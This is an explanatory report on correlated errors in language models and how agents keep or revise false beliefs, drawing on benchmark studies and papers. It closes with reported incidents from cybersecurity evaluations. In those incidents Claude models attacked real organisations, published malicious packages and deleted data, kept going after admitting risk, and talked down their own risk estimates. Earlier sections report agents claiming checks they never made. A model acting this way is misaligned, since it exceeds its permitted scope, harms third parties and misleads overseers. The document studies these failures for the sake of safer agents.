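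The experiment covers one small task, with one program from each combination. The models may also have learned from overlapping training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible confounder.

### Do different models choose the same wrong answer?

The broadest measurements come from multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

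Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when an agent relies on a second model, the reason for their agreement makes little difference, because the second model will confirm the agent's mistake if both choose the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what predicts whether models agree on their errors. On Helm, two models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy added only about 5 points, while a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture 8. More accurate models may agree more because they make few easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on the same misleading questions. Mistakes in the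 answer keys would produce the same pattern, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

In either case, an agent cannot count on better models to give more independent opinions. Two strong models may be wrong together less often than two weak ones, yet have a larger share of their errors in common.

Shared mistakes affect the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

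They also simulated employers that each use a language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since some applicants suit the job better than others. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has far fewer second chances than if the employers judged independently.

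Calculation tasks give a more direct estimate of error correlation. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots that were current in October 2025 on 500 everyday problems, such as computing compound interest. The chatbots got between 45% and 63% right, and the correlations between their errors ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65. At those correlations, five chatbots are equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.9 independent ones. However, an answer had to match the reference to the last displayed digit, and about a third of the errors involved rounding, so part of the correlation may come from the strict grading rather than a shared misunderstanding.

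### Fifteen models and one vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on Colombian law without internet access. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 0.905 and the worst 0.577. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, which is about 19 fewer correct answers than the best model got alone.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, all but five. On about 43 questions, the vote missed the correct answer even though at least one model had it. The vote failed there because it counted the weakest model's answer as much as the best model's, and the models that were wrong chose the same answer too often.

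An agent could not score 98.4% just by asking all 15 models, because it would have to know which one to believe each time. But the figure shows that disagreement is informative even when the majority is wrong. An agent that looks up the law whenever even one of the 15 models disagrees would catch nearly all of the group's mistakes, though it would also look up many answers that were already right.

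Weights based on past accuracy might improve the vote, but an agent facing a new kind of question often has no scored answers to calculate them from. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure of diversity that doesn't need scored answers. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with an ordinary text compressor. Two answers share a lot of structure if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. The method compares the space saved with the saving for the same answers with their bytes shuffled, to remove the effect of length and of which characters the answers contain.

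Tieman and Markou compared pairs of models on ten benchmarks. On all ten, pairs whose answers differed more in structure chose the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once the structural measure was held fixed.

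A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained, but it still helped Tieman and Markou choose groups of five. Under majority vote, the most structurally diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. The tests covered questions with fixed answers, not agents that use tools and take actions.

### What rerunning one model reveals

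The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same model again. An ordinary program generally repeats its mistake when given the same input under the same conditions. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran the 1986 programs with a slightly altered input after each failure. Depending on the fault, the program failed again anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time, since some faults affect only a narrow set of inputs and others affect all nearby inputs.

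A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks its words partly at random. Eckhardt and Lee's model also applies here, with runs in place of programmers and a question's difficulty defined as the chance that a single run gets it wrong. Suppose a language model is right 80% of the time. If each run has an 80% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 11 runs is right 98.8% of the time. If the language model instead always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many runs there are. Testing it with one run per question would give a score of about 80% in both cases.

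Mehta and Datta ran models ten times on each question and found a pattern much closer to the second case. The models answered most questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. For those questions, the nine runs after the first added no information, and an agent that counted ten matching answers as ten pieces of evidence would be as confident in its consistent mistakes as in its correct answers.

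*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It divides a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. The longer the models reasoned before answering, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and the mistake may come at a different point each time.

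The two findings are compatible, partly because they count different things. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions many times. It always gets 70 right, always gets 15 wrong, and gets the other 15 right half the time. The model is perfectly consistent on 85% of the questions, which matches Mehta and Datta's result. In an average run it gives 22.5 wrong answers, and 7.5 of them are on questions it sometimes gets right, so a third of its errors are inconsistent. As tasks grow longer, that share can rise even if many beliefs stay fixed. The Anthropic result also concerns the share of error that is inconsistent, not the total amount of error, so a model whose errors vary more is not necessarily wrong less often.

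### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), reports the most striking success of rerunning. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves.

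Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of the model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. They repeated each call until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is

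1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p at 0.998 and a lead of three votes, the chance of an error on one move is about 1 in 124 million, so the chance of any error over a million moves is less than 1%.

The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step. If the model chose the same wrong move 60% of the time at one position, voting until one move led by three votes would select the wrong move 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues reduced that risk by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that a call had gone wrong in a way other calls might repeat.

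The puzzle also removed the kind of error that reruns cannot fix. All the million moves relied on one correct strategy, which the researchers supplied in the prompt. Voting protected against mistakes in carrying out each step, but the strategy itself was never put to a vote. If it had been wrong, every call would have applied the same wrong rule, and the votes would have been just as decisive.

Rerunning works when a model usually gets a step right and its mistakes differ from run to run. Breaking work into tiny steps helps create those conditions, because each step needs little judgment and its answers are easy to compare. Rerunning fails when the mistake comes from what the model knows, how it reads an ambiguous instruction, or a premise that every run receives. Most questions in Mehta and Datta's tests showed this pattern.

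An agent can learn something about which case it faces by asking the same question a few times. If the answers differ, at least some of them are wrong, and a vote may help. If they all agree, the agent has mostly ruled out a random slip, but it still can't tell a well-founded belief from a consistent error. Rephrasing the question is a slightly stronger test, because it may change which answer the agent is most likely to give. If the agent believes a backup is complete, reading the log ten times would probably expose a misread line, but not an error in the log itself.

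## Experiments on whether agents notice and drop a wrong belief

An agent that wrongly thinks a backup is complete may later see a file count that doesn't match, or get an error when it opens a copy. If it then revises its belief, it loses only what it has staked so far.

### Mistakes planted in a model's history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes lead it to make more. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, more than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, contained a mistake. If a model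 got each turn right 99% of the time, it would take 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the step from one total to the next, so inherited errors did not count against the model. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because of the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

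Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too became less accurate as the planted errors increased. The errors may have this effect because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

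Reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write out their thinking before they answer, did not become less accurate when their earlier answers were wrong. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: training that rewards right answers may make models less likely to continue a pattern, and the models' thinking in each turn did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

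Telling models to recheck the previous total before each turn helped little. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking soon filled their context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because it saw fewer of its own mistakes. This is possible here because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. An agent that could no longer see why it believed a backup was complete might be worse off.

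A planted addition slip differs from a false belief because each wrong total is a separate mistake, and the task contains no premise that the model has reason to question. If the dictionary had listed a wrong number, a reasoning model would presumably have added that wrong number correctly every time. The experiment therefore shows that these reasoning models don't imitate their own slips, but not whether they would question an assumption.

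Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on questions for a general assistant resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated shop and 48% in a simulated household. They warn that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that failed to question a wrong belief. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence that Alex had never received the question.

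The main study covers 95 other failed runs from six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. For each run, the annotator identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. The longest gap was 126 steps. In 42% of runs, an agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent claimed something without any basis, such as the result of a check it never made.

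In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. No agent acted on the evidence in these 60 runs, which make up 88% of the runs with contrary evidence. Agents acted on it in seven runs.

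An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response completely removed the error, and only four responses removed part of it. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so they fell into the same loop in a different form. A record of which plans rest on which beliefs, like the one in de Kleer's truth maintenance system, would at least show what to withdraw.

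The study covers only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents overlook contrary evidence in general. Suppose 1,000 runs begin with a false belief, and the agents correct it in 800 and fail in the other 200. Someone who read only the failures would conclude that agents never correct a false belief, even though these agents did so in four out of five runs.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model labeled the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no figure for how well it agrees with human annotators. The model was told that each run had failed, which made contrary evidence easier to spot than it was for the agents. In 59% of the 88 runs that had human labels, the model placed the fault within one step of the mistake that people considered decisive, though the model and the people were labeling slightly different things. Finally, in more than half of the 29 runs from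 one system, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding program supplied an answer that no agent had given, so a wrong belief may not be the only reason those runs failed.

### When agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also includes successful runs. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. Agents that made a mistake still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. When nothing had visibly gone wrong, they caught the mistake by themselves in only about one run in seven.

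The agents that noticed more of their mistakes recovered less often. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Agents that operated a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environment gave them less help in finding a fix. Because the samples are small, Rahman and colleagues treat these comparisons as indicating only the direction of the differences. The comparisons still suggest that an agent can safely stake more on a belief where tests are plentiful than where they are rare.

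The annotators also labelled individual steps in the software and computer-use runs:

| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

These rates imply an error correlation between neighbouring steps of roughly 0.37 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. These correlations can understate how much depends on one belief, because the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. A step that makes sense given an earlier false belief can therefore count as correct. For example, if an agent misread a log and then deleted ten databases, the annotators might mark only the misreading as wrong and all ten deletions as correct. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

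An agent's confidence gives little warning that it is making a mistake. For *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, through 512 attempts at simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, with at most 50 steps each. On average, the agent was 86% confident in the first wrong step of an attempt. Only 10% of the attempts with a wrong step succeeded.

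The agent also estimated at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Its estimates were 12 percentage points too low on average in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Most attempts still going at that stage were failing, and its estimates did not account for this. A second small model was overconfident by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, was also overconfident at every step when it answered research questions.

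### Do correlated errors make long tasks less reliable?

If one error makes the next more likely, agents should fail long tasks more often than they would if errors were independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that agents do. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in four classes of length, 23,392 attempts in all, and compared the results with what a constant rate of independent errors would produce. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task is like four short ones, the model should complete 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks. If a medium task is like two short ones, it should complete 28.6% of the medium tasks, but it completed 12.1%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the gap to positively correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused.

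The household experiment suggests the opposite. Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49.0% chance that none of them is wrong, but the agent avoided wrong steps 62.2% of the time. Over 50 steps, the product is 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. They argue that such products are too low because successes at different steps are positively correlated.

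Two steps are enough to see what correlation does by itself. If each fails 10% of the time and their error correlation is r, the chance that both succeed is

0.9² + r × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.09r

The chance that both steps succeed is 0.81 if their errors are independent and 0.90 if they are fully shared. Positive correlation raises this chance, just as sharing one backup helped when all ten databases had to survive.

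The error rates from the software-engineering runs have the same effect over a longer task. An agent that errs on 3.0% of the steps that follow a correct step and 40.4% of those that follow a wrong one will err on about 4.8% of its steps in the long run. It would complete 20 steps without an error 37% of the time if its errors were independent, but it does so about 53% of the time because they cluster.

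Correlation alone therefore can't explain a decline steeper than independent errors would produce. A rising error rate can. Suppose the second step fails 30% of the time instead of 10%:

| Two steps | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% error each, both must succeed | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10% and 30% error, both must succeed | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 10% error each, one success is enough | 0.99 | 0.90 |

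In the second row, the chance of success is below the 0.81 predicted from the first step alone, even with the strongest possible correlation. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose even when a model's history contained no mistakes. A rise caused by earlier mistakes would not explain the steeper decline in tasks where one mistake means failure, because further mistakes can't make the result worse.

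The longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, or longer than the calculation assumes. Khanal and colleagues classed a task as short if a person would need up to 5 minutes and long if a person would need 30 to 120 minutes, so a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. With a factor of six, the calculation would predict 19% for Qwen3 30B, slightly below the 22.2% it achieved. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

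The decline also isn't consistently steeper than predicted. When the factor of four is applied to all ten models, eight did better on long tasks than independent errors would imply. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 84.8%, compared with a predicted 74%. But on medium tasks, with a factor of two, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The paper infers that errors are correlated from the shape of the decline, without measuring the correlation, and the decline is too irregular to show whether they are.

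The argument that confusion persists does apply when later steps can repair earlier ones. In the third row of the table, the second step gives the agent another chance to get things right, and shared errors raise the chance of failure from 1% to 10%. When errors tend to follow errors, they cause harm mainly by preventing recovery, so an agent should not count on its next step to catch the mistake in its last one.

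The correlation in the household tasks also depends heavily on what counts as a wrong step. Within repeated attempts at the same game, the correlation between a step's success and having no earlier wrong steps was only 0.035 under the definition above. It was 0.395 when a step counted as successful only if it brought the agent closer to its goal.

An agent that multiplies its stated confidence in each step may still greatly overestimate the chance that every step is right. Positive correlation between steps would make the product too low, so the likely cause is overconfidence at each step. In a separate test on chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence changed the product about ten times as much as dependence between the answers did.

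### Finding the first mistake

An agent could recover from a mistake by restarting just before the step where the run went wrong, but general-purpose models are poor at finding that step. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to name the first mistake in failed runs. The best named the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, though stronger models have come out since. One of the six, GPT-5.5, came within three steps of the mistake about half the time, which may be good enough for a restart. The agent should go back a little further than the model suggests, because restarting too early only repeats some work, while restarting too late keeps the mistake.

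The researchers also trained a small model called Scout on the human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the large models. They did not test it by restarting agents. Instead, Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best attempt according to Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
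| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Choosing among attempts works when each one runs in its own copy of the environment, but an agent deleting a company's real databases can't make five attempts and keep the best. An attempt can also do serious damage that a successful result doesn't show. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

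In the study of 95 failed runs, the annotator judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after a restart. Restoring an agent's state also does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as the renamed chat account.

According to the same annotator, a separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and rechecking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. These are estimates of how often each control could have detected the error. Nobody reran the agents with the controls to measure what they would prevent.

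### Checking a written record of beliefs

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an agent keeps an explicit record of what it believes, how confident it is, what evidence it has, and what it still needs to find out or do. After each action, the agent proposes an update to the record. A checker then looks for contradictions within the record, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed. The agent revises the update before relying on it. The system also detects when the agent has stopped making progress and forces it to try something different.

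These results compare the full system with an agent that simply sees its whole history, and with a version of the system that lacks the consistency check:

| Task and model | Whole history | Record without check | Record with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 73.9% | 88.8% |
| Household tasks, GLM-5.3 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
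| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| Faults in online services, Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3% | 31.1% | 38.8% |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared without the check on LOCA-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents must cope with very long descriptions of their environment. Khanal and colleagues found that a scratchpad for notes did not improve long-task results for any of their ten models and worsened them for some. Writing a belief down preserves it whether it is true or false, so the agent also has to compare it with the evidence.

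The check was much less useful in medical diagnosis, where removing it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The full system also helps less when the model is already good at the task. On the household tasks, it added 26 points for Qwen3.7-Plus but only 4 for GLM-5.3. It also takes a lot of computation. To diagnose a fault in an online service, it used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as working from the whole history.

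The checker runs on the same model as the agent and relies on observations the agent has already made. It could catch the mistake if the agent recorded a backup as complete after seeing an error message, but not if a log line wrongly showed success, because the agent's record would match the evidence.

### Asking a separate model about the risks

Models sometimes take actions that they can identify as dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 328 scenarios in which earlier agents had taken risky actions with simulated tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

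Each model identified the risk more than 98% of the time when it read a short description of the situation and the action. When it read the full record of the agent's actions, it identified the risk in 60% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. When it had to act in the same situation, it behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was not consistently smaller for more capable models.

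The first two scores may overstate how well the models recognise risk, because every scenario was risky and a model that always answered "yes, this is risky" would have scored 100%. The low scores for safe behaviour come from situations chosen because agents had already gone wrong in them, so they don't show how often agents act dangerously in ordinary work.

To make use of what the models knew, Tang and colleagues added two steps before each action. One call to the model turned the agent's situation and proposed action into a short description. Another judged the risk and sent back a criticism if it found one, and the agent then proposed something else. The share of scenarios in which the agent behaved safely rose sharply:

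| Model | Agent alone | Agent told to be careful | Agent with separate risk check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Much of the improvement in several models comes from a warning in the prompt, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

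The risk check was a separate call to the same underlying model as the agent, so it was not independent. It helped because the agent had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it while working on a task. Before a deletion, a second call can raise the question of whether anyone has verified the backup. But if its input describes the backup as complete, the second call has no more reason than the agent to doubt it.

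## The belief that a network was simulated

In four security exercises between January and July 2026, language models took hundreds of actions against real organisations' computers, believing the computers were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these cases on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added the fourth and published a long study of the models' behaviour.

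All the models belonged to the company's Claude family. Each had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The prompt also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

| Model | What it took to be part of the exercise | Harm |
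|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet, which it called a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | The internet, then machines near its target | Broke into one organisation's systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Copied users' data and deleted records |
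| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation's machine | Took control of it and read one person's information |

### More than 1,800 actions after one mistake

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and reached the real internet around action 30. By action 70 it had decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It then spent about 1,300 actions getting an account and publishing the software. Many of those steps, such as looking for an email provider, would seem harmless to someone reviewing them one at a time.

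At about action 81, the model considered that it might be wrong, noting that the registry looked real and that publishing there would then be a real and unacceptable attack. One action later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. It never tested the belief systematically.

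Later evidence did not correct the belief, because the model interpreted it to fit. When security companies' scanners installed the malicious software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Acting in stages would have given little protection, because the model saw the harm and counted it as progress.

Bayes' rule shows how a belief can become immune to evidence. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a network is simulated, and then sees five independent signs that are each twice as likely on a real network. Its confidence should fall to 37%. If the agent instead assumes that a good simulation would produce these signs just as often, its confidence stays at 95%, however many it sees.

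To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed the output of each action, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment for only three outputs, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

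The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the acting model only volunteered its view. The acting model had also read a prompt that said it had no internet access. That was a good reason to doubt at first that the network was real, but not to keep doubting it after hundreds of signs that it was.

The fresh copies were the same model, so they must have done better because they had not seen the earlier work. A fresh copy is therefore a promising check on an agent's reading of evidence, as long as it is not told the agent's conclusion. But Anthropic does not report how often fresh copies would mistake a simulation for a real system, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details.

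The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, which was its most damaging action.

Part of that decline may come from the summaries an agent writes when its history grows too long. The share fell to nearly zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second, so a summary can apparently either entrench a belief or weaken it.

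### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Anthropic then tested whether better evidence would have stopped the attack. Its researchers used a method called resampling: they restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the run, edited what it had just seen, and recorded what it did next. At action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs that the registry was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the registry might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

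Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When the researchers added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued on its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

A budget that sets an agent's stake according to its stated beliefs assumes that the agent will risk less on a belief it begins to doubt. That assumption failed here, because the model expressed far more doubt and still risked just as much. The harm depended on whether the internet was real, regardless of what the model believed. A limit therefore has to work from outside the model, for example by restricting which machines it can reach.

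The belief may still have influenced the model. A model that goes ahead unless it is almost certain that a target is real would also ignore partial evidence and stop at an unambiguous line. But that rule would be reckless, because if attacking a real company does 100 times as much harm as solving the exercise does good, the agent should stop once the chance that the company is real exceeds 1 in 101.

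Mythos 5 gave higher figures than that and still continued. In one replay it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. When the researchers asked the model this kind of question after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. A cap on expected loss would make such revisions dangerous, because an agent that lowered its estimate from 5% to 1% would then be allowed to stake five times as much.

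Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, showed the same mismatch between what a model said and what it did. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so this case is not counted among the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to plant malicious code in a project maintained by a real person.

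Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. With about four additions, the model, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

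Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison often continued while saying, when asked, that the attack would do real harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

### A reminder that wore off

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 of its limits. Near the points where the model had done harm, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

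The other two models studied in depth showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. By the time Mythos 5 published the software, an instruction in its opening prompt would have been more than a thousand turns old. A program that repeats the rule just before each risky action should therefore work better than a single warning at the start, although one replay in ten continued even with such a reminder.

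### One model that tested the belief and one that relied on another

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model, which was about as capable, tested whether the internet was real. It had worked on its assigned target until that machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens to decide whether the network was real. A matching certificate suggested that it was, but some replies seemed impossibly fast for a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet.

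The acting model judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real network, while fresh copies of the model put the figure at 66% for the same evidence. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The model's test was not an independent check, because the same bias affected both its belief and how it read the results.

The model then broke into a real organisation's system, which it took for a target meant for other competitors. Later it recognised the organisation's name and stopped. But in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its chance of stopping eventually depends on how correlated its decisions are. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were fully correlated, 5.5% of runs would stop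 and the rest never would. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Letting the model quit made a large difference. In another replay, the researchers told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no such option. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to abort eight times, but the command did not work, and it went on to attack an outside organisation.

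Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it because it had the right name and was reachable. Adding a record showing that the company was several years old only reduced the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's site from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted lowered the share to 23%, and a message from the operator lowered it to zero.

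Testing whether the company was real would not have changed what Opus 4.7 did, whatever the result. It needed to check its belief that it had permission, but it questioned that belief in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Four runs of Opus 4.7 made this mistake about the same company, so their agreement was not evidence that the company was part of the exercise. During the attack, the model also found accounts with names such as "ctf", the usual abbreviation for this kind of exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. One agent's mistake can leave traces that the next agent takes as evidence for the same belief.

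### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the systems they found were simulated. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they reached this conclusion "arguably reasonably". The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the program that runs a model and carries out its actions.) But it added that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

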